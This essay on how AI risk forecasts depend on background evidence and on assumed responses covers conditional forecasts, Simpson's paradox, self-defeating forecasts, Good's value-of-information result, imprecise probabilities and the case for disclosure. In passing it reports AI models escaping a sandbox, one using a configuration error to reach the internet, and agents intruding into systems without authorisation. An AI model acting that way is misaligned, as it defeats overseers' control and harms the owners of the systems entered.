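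0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 21% = 5%.

The risk is 5% if companies keep their safeguards and 21% if they drop them. A minister who reads only "5%" might conclude that the risk is too small to justify making companies pay for safeguards, and let them drop the safeguards.

Most of what Ben assumes, such as the price of computer chips in 2027, will be the same whatever his readers do. The safeguards he assumes may well depend on his readers, because the people who read risk forecasts are often the people who decide about safeguards. Readers can most easily mistake a low forecast for a sign that safeguards are unnecessary when the safeguards work well, because effective safeguards keep the forecast low.

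The 5% doesn't tell the minister how much the safeguards matter. With the same 80% chance of safeguards, all of these beliefs lead to it:

| Risk with safeguards | Risk without | Overall forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 21% | 5% |
| 4% | 9% | 5% |
| 5% | 5% | 5% |

Readers can also make the opposite mistake. If Ben published only the 21%, someone might take it as his prediction, even though he thinks companies will probably have safeguards.

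### "As fast as is technically feasible"

The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, had trouble with this assumption in its own work. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, April 2025) predicted when AI would program better than any human, and stated that it assumed "no government or self-imposed slowdown". Later forecasts were less clear about this assumption. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI so useful that an AI company would rather lay off all its human programmers than stop using it. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) gave medians of November 2027 for Kokotajlo, January 2029 for Halstead and January 2030 for Lifland, all assuming that progress goes "as fast as is technically feasible".

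The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* admits that the group hadn't been clear about whether its forecasts allowed for slowdowns. Its supplementary materials implied that they did, but the forecasters hadn't thought much about it, and some had explicitly assumed no slowdowns. We therefore can't tell how much of Kokotajlo's move from mid-2028 to November 2027 came from new evidence. If he was allowing for a slowdown in April, dropping that allowance would have brought his date forward by itself.

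The group thinks forecasts with this condition are more informative than guesses about how likely various slowdowns are. That is true for a government deciding whether to slow AI down, which needs to know what will happen if it doesn't. But a student choosing a career needs a forecast that includes the possibility of a slowdown. If she accepts Kokotajlo's forecast of 50% by November 2027 without a serious slowdown, thinks a serious slowdown is 30% likely, and would lower the forecast to 10% if one happened, her overall forecast is 0.7 × 50% + 0.3 × 10% = 38%.

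Companies did slow down in 2026. Two days after the August update, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that OpenAI had paused frontier training because an unreleased model had escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet (The Straits Times, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026). This pause lasted 11 days (The Tribune, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*). Reuters reported that OpenAI had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). A successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, was out by 19 November (Zvi, *AI #195*).

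Strictly, then, the August condition was false at one leading company almost as soon as the group published it. This probably made little difference to the dates. Even if the September pause delayed an automated coder by the full 11 days, that is small compared with the 26 months between Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians, and another company might build one first. Shelving a release may cause no delay, since the company can keep using the model internally. The pauses matter more as evidence about the student's 30%. She should now expect more short pauses after incidents, but an 11-day pause gives her little reason to expect a year-long halt.

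In November the group brought its dates forward sharply. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027, which is roughly when a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. The forecast assumes "no substantial deliberate slowdown". This is a looser condition than the one in August, because an 11-day pause is slower than technically feasible but hardly substantial. The post's full title omits the condition and describes the "intelligence explosion" as looking likely to happen in 2027 after all. The post also urges the whole industry to pause, so the group hopes the condition will not hold.

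Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, disagreed with the group and put the chance of such a researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He also noted that timelines lengthen if companies or governments limit progress. If his forecast includes that possibility and theirs doesn't, the two may not conflict. For example, someone who puts the chance at 55% if nobody slows AI down, and sees a 20% chance of a slowdown that would rule out such a researcher in 2027, has an overall forecast of 44%.

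### Two surveys with the response written in

A survey question can tell respondents what response to the risk to assume. In March 2026, Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a talk at Harvard on the case that advanced AI could cause human extinction, and Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then presented counterarguments. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of the audience. The survey used the question about human extinction and disempowerment that AI researchers had answered in 2023, and added an instruction: "Assume that companies developing AI technology proceed largely unimpeded by external intervention."

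Among the 89 people who answered both before and after the event, the median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range. The median researcher, who was given no such instruction, had said 5%. Kestin and Soares mention several other possible reasons for the gap. The audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title. They picked from seven ranges, whereas the researchers wrote a number. AI had also improved considerably in the two years between the surveys.

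Nobody gave the same people both versions of the question, but we can work out how much the instruction would have to do to explain the gap alone. By the law of total probability, a person's overall forecast is at least

P(unimpeded) × P(catastrophe|unimpeded).

Someone who would say 5% without the instruction and 50% with it must think there is at most a 10% chance that companies will proceed unimpeded. That is a lot of confidence in regulators, so most of the gap probably has other causes.

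The instruction rules out only *external* intervention, so it allows for OpenAI deciding to pause its own training, although a pause would conflict with "as fast as is technically feasible". After the event, 96% of the 89 people also agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. A newspaper report that the audience "expects" a catastrophe with 70% probability would omit the response that nearly all of them wanted.

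The two scenarios in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* also differ in the response they assume. "Business as usual" meant that organisations and governments carry on as they are and add no new measures against AI risks. In the other scenario they make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to address those risks. These are the experts' average probabilities of a catastrophic result within five years for three of the risks:

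| Risk | Business as usual | With mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% |
| Competition between developers | 16.6% | 7% |

With mitigations, the number of risks above 10% drops from 18 of the 24 to five, although none falls below 5%. The study doesn't estimate how likely either scenario is, so neither set of figures is a forecast of what will happen. Someone who thinks the two scenarios are equally likely and the only possibilities would put the risk from dangerous capabilities at about 17%.

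The experts' assumptions are also unclear. They answered between September and November 2025, so "existing practices" means the practices of that autumn, and it is debatable whether OpenAI's pauses in 2026 were an existing practice or a new measure. The researchers kept the description of mitigations short because they worried that a specific figure, such as a percentage of GDP, would anchor the answers. They acknowledge that the experts may have imagined different policies. If one expert imagined a duty to report incidents and another imagined a licence for every large model, the fall from 21.5% to 12% doesn't measure the effect of either policy.

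An expert could also have treated the mitigations as evidence of danger. She might infer that governments had finally made an effort because something had frightened them, and raise her estimate of the underlying risk. The fall in her forecast would then understate the effect of mitigation.

### Learning of a response and bringing one about

This is the difference between the two kinds of supposition in the fire alarm example, and it can reverse the apparent effect of a policy. Suppose AI is either highly dangerous or not very dangerous, with equal probability. If the danger is high, governments respond 90% of the time, and the response cuts the risk of a major incident from 40% to 20%. If the danger is low, they respond 10% of the time, and the response cuts the risk from 2% to 1%. In 2,000 possible futures, we would expect:

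| | Response | No response |
|---|---|---|
| High danger | 180 incidents in 900 futures (20%) | 40 in 100 (40%) |
| Low danger | 1 in 100 (1%) | 18 in 900 (2%) |
| All futures | 181 in 1,000 (18%) | 58 in 1,000 (6%) |

The response halves the risk at both levels of danger, but incidents are still three times as common in futures with a response as in futures without one, because 90% of the futures with a response are highly dangerous, compared with 10% of the others.

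If a government imposes the response in every future, there will be 200 incidents in the 1,000 high-danger futures and 10 in the rest, a risk of 10.5%. If it prevents the response in every future, there will be 400 incidents in the high-danger futures and 20 in the rest, a risk of 21%. Learning that a response has occurred should raise our forecast from 12%, the average over all 2,000 futures, to 18%, but a government's decision to impose one whatever the danger should lower it to 10.5%.

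The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes "do(R)" for bringing R about. With R for the response, the two calculations are

P(A|R) = P(high|R) × 20% + P(low|R) × 1% = 0.9 × 20% + 0.1 × 1% = 18.1%,

P(A|do(R)) = P(high) × 20% + P(low) × 1% = 0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 1% = 10.5%.

The two formulas use the same risks and differ only in the weights. Learning of a response raises our probability of high danger from 50% to 90%, but imposing one leaves it at 50%, because our decision isn't evidence of how dangerous AI is. The second formula works only if the danger level alone affects both the response and the incident. If rich countries respond more often and also run more AI agents, for example, we would have to separate the futures by wealth as well.

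### Simpson's paradox

Simpson's paradox occurs when a comparison goes one way within every group and the other way in the total. It is named after Edward Simpson, who described it in 1951. The reversal happens because the two sides of the comparison contain the groups in different proportions. Deciding whether to act on the group results or the total is harder than explaining the reversal.

In our example, we should compare the risks within each group. But suppose the response is a safety certificate, which governments introduce in a randomly chosen half of the futures. In the table, "high danger" becomes "companies use AI agents widely" and "low danger" becomes "companies use few AI agents". The certificate makes each agent safer, but it also reassures customers, so companies use agents widely 90% of the time with a certificate and 10% of the time without one. The numbers in the table stay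 the same, but now we should compare the totals, because the certificate *causes* the wide use and so raises the overall risk from 6% to 18%.

So a government can't use the table to decide what to do unless it also knows whether the danger led to the response or resulted from it. Ana and Ben could agree on every probability in the table and still give opposite advice if they disagreed about which caused the other.

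We should expect this problem in real records of AI incidents, because responses tend to follow danger. Both of OpenAI's pauses came after models had got past their restrictions, so companies that pause might well have more recorded escapes than those that don't. Investigating also adds incidents to the record, so a company that never looked would have fewer to report. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents since it began reviewing the agents' behaviour in July.

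### Conditional questions and decision markets

Suppose a forecasting site asks how likely a major incident is if governments respond. The site can score the answers only in futures where governments do respond, and 18% of those have an incident. A forecaster who answers 10.5%, the number a policymaker needs, will on average get a worse score than one who answers 18%.

The same problem affects decision markets, an idea of the economist Robin Hanson. In one market, traders buy tickets that pay $100 if an incident happens, but all trades are cancelled if governments don't respond to the risk. A second market sells the same tickets, but all trades are cancelled if governments do respond. If traders expect the pattern in our table, the price will be about $18 in the first market and $6 in the second. An official who chooses the policy with the lower price will decide against a response and face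 a 21% risk of an incident.

The prices would be more useful if officials promised to follow them and ignore everything else. Traders who know no more about the danger than we do would then learn nothing about it from the decision, so the fair prices would be $10.50 and $21. But traders may suspect that officials will also act on secret briefings, in which case they would again take a response as a sign of greater danger. Officials could avoid this by announcing a 5% chance that they will decide by coin toss, and cancelling all trades unless the toss takes place. The result of a toss is unrelated to the danger, so the fair prices would again be $10.50 and $21. However, officials would sometimes have to follow the toss, which would be hard to defend if it meant going without safeguards against a catastrophe.

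Survey organisers can more simply ask respondents to assume that the response happens for a reason unrelated to the danger, such as a court ruling on an old law, or ask them to estimate the risk separately for each level of danger.

"No substantial deliberate slowdown" can also be read both ways. If governments slow AI down mainly when its progress alarms them, then learning that none has done so suggests that progress was not alarming, and a forecaster should expect later dates. If the forecaster instead removes the slowdown and leaves everything else unchanged, the dates become earlier. The AI Futures Project presumably means the second, since in August it asked how fast progress could technically go.

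### Forecasts that change their own outcome

So far, Ben's forecast has affected the risk only when the minister misread it. But forecasts can also change what people do when they read them correctly. If Ben publishes 21% and every company then installs safeguards, the risk falls to 1%. A forecast like this, which looks wrong because people took it seriously, is self-defeating.

Let r be the number Ben publishes and g(r) the risk after people have reacted to it. His forecast is consistent if g(r) = r, so that it is still correct once everyone has read it. Suppose the chance that companies adopt strong safeguards is 16 times the published risk, up to a maximum of 100%. With risks of 1% and 21% as before,

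g(r) = 21% − 20% × (16 × r) = 21% − 3.2 × r, for r up to 6.25%.

| Published forecast | Chance of safeguards | Resulting risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 16% | 17.8% |
| 3% | 48% | 11.4% |
| 5% | 80% | 5% |
| 10% | 100% | 1% |

Only a forecast of 5% is consistent, and Ben might not find it by trial and error. If he publishes 4%, the risk becomes 8.2%. If he corrects his forecast to 8.2%, the risk falls to 1%, and if he then publishes 1%, the risk rises to 17.8%. From there his forecasts alternate between 1% and 17.8% forever. He has to work out how people will react and solve the equation instead.

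A consistent number always exists if g is continuous, meaning that a tiny change in the forecast never makes the resulting risk jump. The resulting risk can't be below the forecast at r = 0 or above it at r = 100%, so the two must be equal at some r from 0 to 100%. Herbert Simon used an argument of this kind in 1954 to show that a pollster could publish a correct election forecast even if the forecast changed how people voted.

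If a government acts exactly when the published risk reaches 10%, no forecast can match the risk that results from publishing it. Any forecast below 10% leads to a risk of 21%, and any forecast of 10% or more leads to a risk of 1%. Uncertainty about the threshold helps because the chance of action then rises gradually with the forecast, so g no longer jumps.

Several forecasts can also be consistent with the responses they cause. Suppose a forecast above 10% convinces companies that powerful AI is close and sets off a race, which raises the risk to 30%, while a lower forecast leaves it at 3%. Either 3% or 30% would be correct if Ben published it. He can't choose between them using his evidence, and his choice partly determines what happens.

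Even if only one forecast is consistent, Ben may not want to publish it. In the table, he could reduce the risk from 5% to 1% by exaggerating it as 10%. This would also improve his expected Brier score from 0.0475 to 0.018, because the safeguards make the incident so rare. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule only if the forecast doesn't affect the event.

Ben can avoid most of these difficulties by publishing both of his conditional forecasts, 1% with safeguards and 21% without, and explaining that they describe the effect of installing safeguards. If companies read the forecasts and install safeguards, they change the probability that safeguards will be installed, but neither forecast becomes wrong. The minister also gets the information she needs for her decision.

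As with other conditional forecasts, the outcome can test only one of the two forecasts. If the industry takes the AI Futures Project's advice and pauses, nobody will find out whether a superhuman AI researcher would have arrived in 2027. If companies pause for a few weeks and no such researcher appears, people will argue about whether the slowdown was "substantial". The group could prevent that argument by stating in advance how many companies would have to stop training, and for how long.

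## Which background should guide a decision

The minister could decide about safeguards because Ben gave her a forecast for each option. Someone deciding whether an incident is likely enough to guard against needs a single probability, which a list of forecasts based on different background information doesn't provide.

Suppose Ben, Ana and Chen each run computer systems that would lose $100 million if incident A happened. Each can buy a precaution that would prevent the whole loss. If they care only about the average cost, they should buy it when

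P(A) × $100 million > price.

At a price of $8 million, the precaution pays for itself if the probability is above 8%. At $2 million, it pays above 2%.

| Forecaster | Expected loss without the precaution | At $8 million | At $2 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben (5%) | $5 million | Refuses | Buys |
| Chen (10%) | $10 million | Buys | Buys |
| Ana (30%) | $30 million | Buys | Buys |

At the lower price, all three forecasts lead to the same decision, so nobody needs to settle which one to use. At the higher price, Ana and Chen make the same decision even though their forecasts are 20 points apart. Ben's forecast is only five points from Chen's, but Ben decides differently. Someone who has heard all three forecasts may agree that each is correct given its background information, but they still have to either buy the precaution or not.

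As Hájek concedes, making every probability relative removes the question of which one is true, but John Smith's insurer still has to choose one.

### Ayer's challenge

In 1957 the philosopher A. J. Ayer used this problem against theories like Keynes's, on which a probability is a logical relation between propositions. If K supports A to degree 5%, and K and E together support it to degree 30%, both statements are equally true. Why, then, should Ana, who knows both K and E, act on 30% rather than 5%? And why should Ben, whose 5% is already correct relative to K, bother to find out about E?

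In 1950, Carnap had given a rule that covers Ana's case. When we apply probabilities to a real decision, we should use the probability given our total evidence, meaning all the relevant evidence we have. Under Carnap's rule, an AI company may not act on the public record and ignore its own alarming test reports. But the rule doesn't explain why we should follow it, which is what Ayer was asking.

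The rule that a forecast should use all the available evidence can be hard to follow. Suppes (1966), in *Probabilistic Inference and the Concept of Total Evidence*, discusses estimates of how long a man called Jones will live, each of which leaves out part of what we know about his age. The missing part is easy to add. But if Jones is a personal acquaintance, we may know so much about him that we can't set it all out. An engineer with ten years of tacit experience can't set out everything she knows either, so nobody else can check that her forecast takes it all into account.

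### Why free evidence is worth having

The statistician I. J. Good answered the other half of Ayer's challenge, why Ben should look for more evidence, in a 1967 note. Frank Ramsey had found a similar proof decades earlier, but it wasn't published until 1990. *Probability as a Guide to Life* (Beebee and Papineau, 1997) explains the idea with three closed boxes, one of which contains a ball. The ball is equally likely to be in any of them, and you can bet £2 against someone else's £3 that it is in box 1.

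If you decide now, you should decline, because a one-in-three chance of collecting £5 is worth only £1.67. If you may look in box 3 first, one time in three you will find the ball there and decline. Otherwise, the ball is equally likely to be in box 1 or box 2, so the bet is worth £2.50 and you should accept. Accepting then gains you 50p on average, and this happens two times in three, so looking first is worth about 33p.

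The general proof has the same structure. Let a be the action that looks best now, and let EU stand for expected utility, the average value of an action's results weighted by their probabilities. Then

EU(a) = P(E) × EU(a|E) + P(not E) × EU(a|not E).

If you first learn whether E is true, you can choose the best action in each case:

P(E) × (best EU given E) + P(not E) × (best EU given not E).

Given E, the best action is at least as good as action a, and the same holds given not E. So the second sum can't be smaller than the first, and it is larger if one of the answers would make you switch to a better action.

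Ben thinks there is a 10% chance that a report like Ana's exists. If he decides without finding out, he refuses the $8 million precaution because his expected loss without it is $5 million. If he finds out first and there is a report, he buys the precaution. He then pays $8 million instead of facing an expected loss of $30 million, which saves him $22 million on average. If there is no report, the risk is 2.2% and he still refuses. Finding out is therefore worth 10% × $22 million = $2.2 million to him.

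| Price of the precaution | Ben's choice without asking | His choice if he asks | Value of asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 million | Buys | Buys either way | $0 |
| $4 million | Buys | Buys only if there is a report | $1.6 million |
| $8 million | Refuses | Buys only if there is a report | $2.2 million |
| $40 million | Refuses | Refuses either way | $0 |

The report's value to Ben depends on the price of the precaution. At $2 million or $40 million, the report is worthless to him because no result would change what he does. At $8 million, he would not buy the precaution without the report, so the report is valuable only because a warning would lead him to buy it. At $4 million, he would buy the precaution by default, and the report is valuable because a reassuring result would save him that money.

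Good's result depends on several assumptions. The evidence must be free, and Ben must still have the same options after he receives it. He must expect to update by Bayes' rule and then choose the best action. Asking for the evidence must not change the event. Most of these assumptions can fail in AI incidents. If the report takes three months to arrive, the agent may do its damage in the meantime, and a report that describes a security flaw may help someone exploit it.

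Good's result is also about the average outcome, calculated with Ben's present probabilities. If the ball is in box 2, looking in box 3 leads you to accept a bet and lose it.

The proof doesn't explain why Ana should use evidence she already has. The 10% in Ben's calculation is the probability of a report given K alone. Ana knows that there is a report, so if she averages over the cases with and without one, she has already set aside part of what she knows. Beebee and Papineau acknowledge that they have no explanation of why we should act on the probability given all our information, and they take it as a basic truth about rational action. Given that principle, Good's proof explains why it is worth getting more information. This answers only part of Ayer's challenge, but a full answer may be impossible, since any argument for using our evidence would have to start from some evidence.

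### Acting on what one knows

Beebee and Papineau take as a basic truth a version of Carnap's rule for objective probabilities. They hold that a person should act on the objective probability of an outcome relative to what they know about the situation. The alternative is to act on the "single-case" probability, which takes every relevant fact into account, known or not.

In their example, a machine makes one of two devices at random. Device A prints "heads" with 80% probability and device B with 20%. You have one of its devices but don't know which kind, and Alma offers you £2 to your £1 that it will print "heads". The single-case probability is already either 80% or 20%, but you should act on 50% and accept, since you have an even chance of collecting £3 for your £1.

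If the device is a B, you would have done better to decline the bet. Beebee and Papineau reply by comparing you with Dorinda, who gets the same offer for a device that she knows has a 50% single-case probability of printing "heads". Her bet is no better than yours, because people who take either bet can expect to make money equally fast. If your device has already printed "heads" twice, you should act on a probability of 13/17, or about 76%, although the single-case probability of "heads" on the next print was never 76%.

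An observer who knows about Ana's report can say that buying the precaution would have been better, but that doesn't mean Ben made a bad decision given what he knew. He can be criticised for not asking, if asking would have taken little effort.

The defence works only where there is an objective probability for Ben's degree of belief to match. Beebee and Papineau require such a probability to rest on a stable general fact, such as the proportion of machine parts of a certain kind that fail. If all you know is that a black box makes coins, they think there is no correct degree of belief that its next coin will land heads, because such boxes have too little in common. Small intrusions by AI agents may be regular enough to support a probability. It is doubtful that $100 million incidents are regular enough, and human extinction looks much more like the black box. Their principle therefore doesn't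 rule out acting on a degree of belief about extinction, but it can't be used to work out which one is correct.

A person's knowledge also includes how people who know more behave. Beebee and Papineau consider a case where Alma can secretly tell the devices apart. You should then act on the probability of "heads" *given that Alma is offering these odds*, which may be well below 50%. Similarly, if an AI company keeps its test reports secret and offers Ben a discount for accepting liability for any damage its agents cause, the offer is evidence about what the reports contain.

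### Evidence spread over several people

Under Carnap's rule, Ben should refuse the $8 million precaution while Ana and Chen should buy it. These recommendations don't contradict each other if the three protect separate systems. But suppose they form a committee that has to make one decision. None of them has the committee's total evidence, K & E & F, and voting doesn't pool their evidence.

Even a unanimous vote can be wrong. If the precaution costs $40 million, it is worth buying only if the probability is above 40%, and all three members vote against it. But if the two reports are independent in the sense needed for merging, the probability given both is 47.5%, and the committee should buy the precaution. If it costs $8 million, the committee doesn't need the exact probability. With the frequencies we assumed earlier for the two reports, every possible combined probability is at least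 22%, which is high enough to justify buying it.

Buchanan and Dogramaci (2024), in *Belief about Probability*, hold that a credence is a belief about how probable something is on the evidence, and that we should each judge such beliefs, our own or other people's, by the evidence we have now. On this view, Ana should call Ben's 5% incorrect even though he reasoned well. She should say the same of her own earlier forecast if it no longer fits what she knows. This explains why "5%, given K" is of little use to her as advice, even if the label is accurate.

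But this view doesn't give anyone's evidence priority. If Ana and Chen can't share their reports, they should judge each other's forecasts by different standards, and the view doesn't give their committee a number to act on. In practice they can at least exchange forecasts, which gives each of them new evidence.

### The case for disclosure

Ben would pay up to $2.2 million to learn whether a report like Ana's exists. If twenty companies face the same decision, the answer is worth $44 million to them in total. Ana's employer gets none of that money by publishing the report, and it may lose customers. Good's proof shows that Ben should want free evidence, but it doesn't show that anyone has a reason to give it to him. If publishing would cost the employer $5 million, it has a financial reason not to publish, even though publishing would leave everyone together $39 million better off.

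This is an argument for requiring companies to disclose alarming reports, or for paying them to do so. A requirement would also make silence informative. When companies can hide such reports, Ben can't tell whether no report exists or one is being kept secret, so he has to stay near 5% when he hears nothing. If he trusts companies to disclose every alarming report, hearing nothing lowers his forecast to 2.2%, and he can safely skip the $4 million precaution.

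When decision-makers receive information also matters. For about four weeks after OpenAI documented the Medicare intrusion internally, the agency that ran the website had to decide how to protect it without knowing about the intrusion.

Warning companies in confidence is sometimes better than publishing a report in full. Suppose five of the twenty companies can't get the precaution, and publishing an alarming report would help people misuse the agent, raising the risk to those five from 30% to 50%. Such a report exists in 10% of cases, so publication costs the five companies an average of 5 × 10% × 20% × $100 million = $10 million. The other fifteen gain $33 million, so publication is still worthwhile overall. But warning all twenty companies in confidence, if the employer can do so, would keep the gain and avoid most of the harm. The public then couldn't check the evidence, which becomes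 a problem if a government wants to use it to justify a law.

### Whether AI risk probabilities can inform policy

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that governments shouldn't act on published probabilities for the largest AI risks, because a state has to justify its use of power to the people it affects. If a government stops a company from releasing an AI model that anyone could download and modify, the company can ask why, and "a forecaster said 10%" is not an adequate answer unless the forecaster can explain the 10%. Narayanan and Kapoor don't object to private decision makers using such forecasts.

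They consider how a forecaster might convince a sceptic:

- The forecaster could use the frequency of similar events. But extinct animals, the industrial revolution and mass accidents tell us nearly nothing about whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.
- The forecaster could use a reliable theory. Astronomers have one for asteroids, based partly on thousands of small impacts, but nobody has a comparable model of AI development and the response of governments.
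- The forecaster could ask for trust in their judgement. But in the 2022 forecasting tournament, a quarter of the AI experts gave AI extinction by 2100 at least 12%, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave it a probability close to zero.

In their view, a good track record doesn't solve the problem, because it is hard to use scores to detect people who exaggerate small risks. They imagine two forecasters who always know the true probability, one who reports it exactly and one who never reports less than 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly from 0% to 100%, they calculate that it would take about a trillion events for the Brier score to have a 95% chance of ranking the better forecaster first.

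That figure is so large partly because the two forecasters predict different sets of events, so luck doesn't cancel out when they are compared. If they predict the same events, about 80,000 events are enough, or roughly 800 if every event has a true probability below 1%. Exaggeration is therefore easier to detect than Narayanan and Kapoor suggest, as long as there are hundreds of comparable rare events. There are no comparable events for human extinction, so their conclusion still holds in the case they care about.

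They also suspect that the published numbers are too high, because people who worry about AI are more likely to study it or take up forecasting it. They leave aside reasons why forecasters might underestimate the risk, because they think those who want to restrict people's freedom have the burden of proof. They also doubt that officials know how to use the numbers. Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because she put p(doom) at only 15%.

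One reply is that officials can't avoid probabilities by ignoring the published ones. If a government refuses to spend $8 billion on a programme to prevent a $100 trillion loss, its decision makes financial sense only if the programme would lower the risk by less than 0.008 percentage points, whether or not officials have considered that number. Price (2024), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, makes the same point about risk management in general, where probabilities are often imprecise and contested. He argues that we have to work with rough estimates when a choice can't be avoided and doing nothing is one of the options.

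Narayanan and Kapoor could accept this reply, since they don't want governments to do nothing and the reply doesn't make a poor estimate any better. But it does mean that refusing to act needs a justification too. They claim that restricting AI development would probably *increase* existential risk, which is also a judgement about probabilities. A reader of their essay asked how they could be confident of that if the risk is so hard to estimate.

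Price's main argument is that the more severe a possible harm is, the less probable it needs to be to deserve serious attention. For example, if spending $8 million would prevent a $100 million loss, the precaution is worth its cost when the loss is more than 8% likely. If the same spending would prevent a $100 billion loss, the threshold is 0.008%. Price first made this argument with Matthew Connolly in 2023, in response to an editorial in *Nature* that dismissed talk of an AI "doomsday", so it isn't a direct answer to Narayanan and Kapoor.

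One of Price's examples is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 after managers overruled engineers who had warned that cold weather could make its seals fail. NASA's managers said they aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of one in 100,000, while its engineers put the risk nearer one in 100. For AI that could endanger humanity, Price suggests accepting a risk no higher than that of a serious accident on a commercial flight, about one in 10 million. This limit means little until somebody decides whether one flight corresponds to a year of AI development, a new model or the whole project.

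A low bar could also lead to absurd results, since anyone could demand our money by describing a big enough disaster. Price answers that the claimed probabilities for AI are "very far from tiny", and cites a 2021 survey of people who work on long-term AI risk, in which the median answer was 30%. Narayanan and Kapoor would reply that they don't trust those numbers. Price has a stronger argument when he points out that leading scientists in the field share the worry. To dismiss it, someone would have to be confident enough, given the stakes, that all of those scientists are wrong.

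His argument supports studying the risk and taking modest precautions much better than it supports taking drastic ones. The simple formula assumes that the precaution works and has no disastrous side effects. If a restriction on AI lowers one extinction risk by 0.1 percentage points but raises another by 0.2 points, extinction is equally bad in both cases, so we have to compare the two changes in probability. The low threshold for acting doesn't help us do that.

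### Using a range of probabilities

If nobody can defend a precise number, we could use a range. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* describes models that depart from the orthodox view of belief in this and related ways. They are used in fields from statistics to behavioural economics. In the most common version, a person has a set of probability functions instead of one. Each function follows the usual rules of probability, and the person updates each one on new evidence by Bayes' rule.

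Suppose Ben thinks the public record supports any probability of A from 3% to 12%. Without the precaution, he faces an expected loss of somewhere between $3 million and $12 million. He now needs a rule for choosing with a range, and the common rules disagree about the $8 million precaution:

| Rule | Comparison | Ben's choice |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid the worst expected result | Pay $8 million or face up to $12 million | Buy |
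| Keep the greatest possible regret small | Buying could be $5 million too expensive, refusing $4 million | Refuse |
| Reject only what no number in the range favours | 3% favours refusing and 12% favours buying | Either |

The worst-result rule protects people from disaster, but it uses only the top of the range, so Ben would buy the precaution even if his range ran from 0.1% to 12%. The regret rule uses both ends, but its ranking of two options can change when a third becomes available. The permissive rule reflects Ben's uncertainty but leaves him without a decision.

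Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that suit many estimates of AI risk and do more good than harm even if the risk is negligible. In effect, a policy has to be worthwhile at the lowest estimate in the range. The $2 million precaution, which Ben, Ana and Chen would all buy, fails this test if the lowest estimate is 0%, unless it has some other benefit, such as fewer ordinary break-ins. The rule is a sensible way to find policies that almost everyone can accept. As a limit on what governments may do, it would rule out every costly measure whose only purpose is to prevent a catastrophe. The reader who questioned Narayanan and Kapoor's confidence asked whether policies shouldn't also have to work if the risk is high.

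Using a range of probabilities can also make free evidence look harmful. Suppose Alma has tossed a fair coin and covered it. She offers Ben a bet in which he wins £2 if the coin landed heads and loses £1 if it landed tails. His probability of heads is exactly 50%, so the bet is worth 50p to him. He has no idea whether a certain laboratory has an alarming report, so his probability for that ranges from 0% to 100%. Someone who knows both facts offers to tell him whether exactly one of the statements "the coin landed heads" and "the laboratory has a report" is true.

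If Ben hears that they match, the probability of heads becomes the probability of the report, which could be anything from 0% to 100%. If he hears that they don't match, the probability of heads becomes the probability of no report, which could also be anything. Statisticians call this widening "dilation". Under the worst-result rule, he would refuse the bet after either answer. Since he can foresee this, he should pay almost 50p *not* to be told. Good's proof no longer applies because it assumes a single probability function.

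Evidence may also fail to narrow a very wide range. If Ben starts with a range of 1% to 20% and reads a report with a likelihood ratio of 8, his range moves to about 7.5% to 67%. The new range is wide, but he would now buy the precaution at $7 million under any of the three rules. If he starts with every probability between 0% and 100%, his range stays the same, because every probability he might end up with can be reached from some starting probability. Someone who wants to learn from evidence therefore can't start with complete ignorance.

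Some philosophers conclude that we should express our uncertainty about what to believe as a further probability. If Ben considers 3% and 12% equally reasonable, he can act on the average, 7.5%, and refuse the $8 million precaution. This gives him one number and restores Good's result, but it hides the disagreement that the range showed. As a practical compromise, Ben can check whether his decision changes within the range. He would take a $2 million precaution and refuse a $15 million one at every probability from 3% to 12%. He needs to choose a rule or look for more evidence only if the precaution costs between $3 million and $12 million.

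### What a usable forecast should state

Narayanan and Kapoor ask forecasters to explain how they reached their numbers and what evidence they considered, so that officials can judge whether the justification is good enough. They praise the 2022 tournament for doing so, and think officials should ignore surveys that only report averages. Forecasters who believe that every probability is relative have a further reason to give these details, because their numbers are incomplete without them. Ben could publish his forecast in this form:

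| Part | Ben's entry |
|---|---|
| Event | An AI agent causes at least $100 million of damage in systems it was not authorised to enter |
| Deadline | The end of 2027, counting only damage done in that year |
| Probability | 5% |
| Suppositions | None |
| Main evidence | Incidents that companies have made public, but no unpublished test reports |
| Assumed response | An 80% chance of strong safeguards, with a risk of 1% if companies install them and 21% if they don't |
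| What would change it | A report as alarming as Ana's (10% likely) would raise it to 30%, and proof that there is none would lower it to 2.2% |

With this information, Ana can see that Ben hasn't read her report and that she shouldn't lower her forecast to match his. An official considering a safeguards law can use the 1% and the 21% and ignore the 5%.

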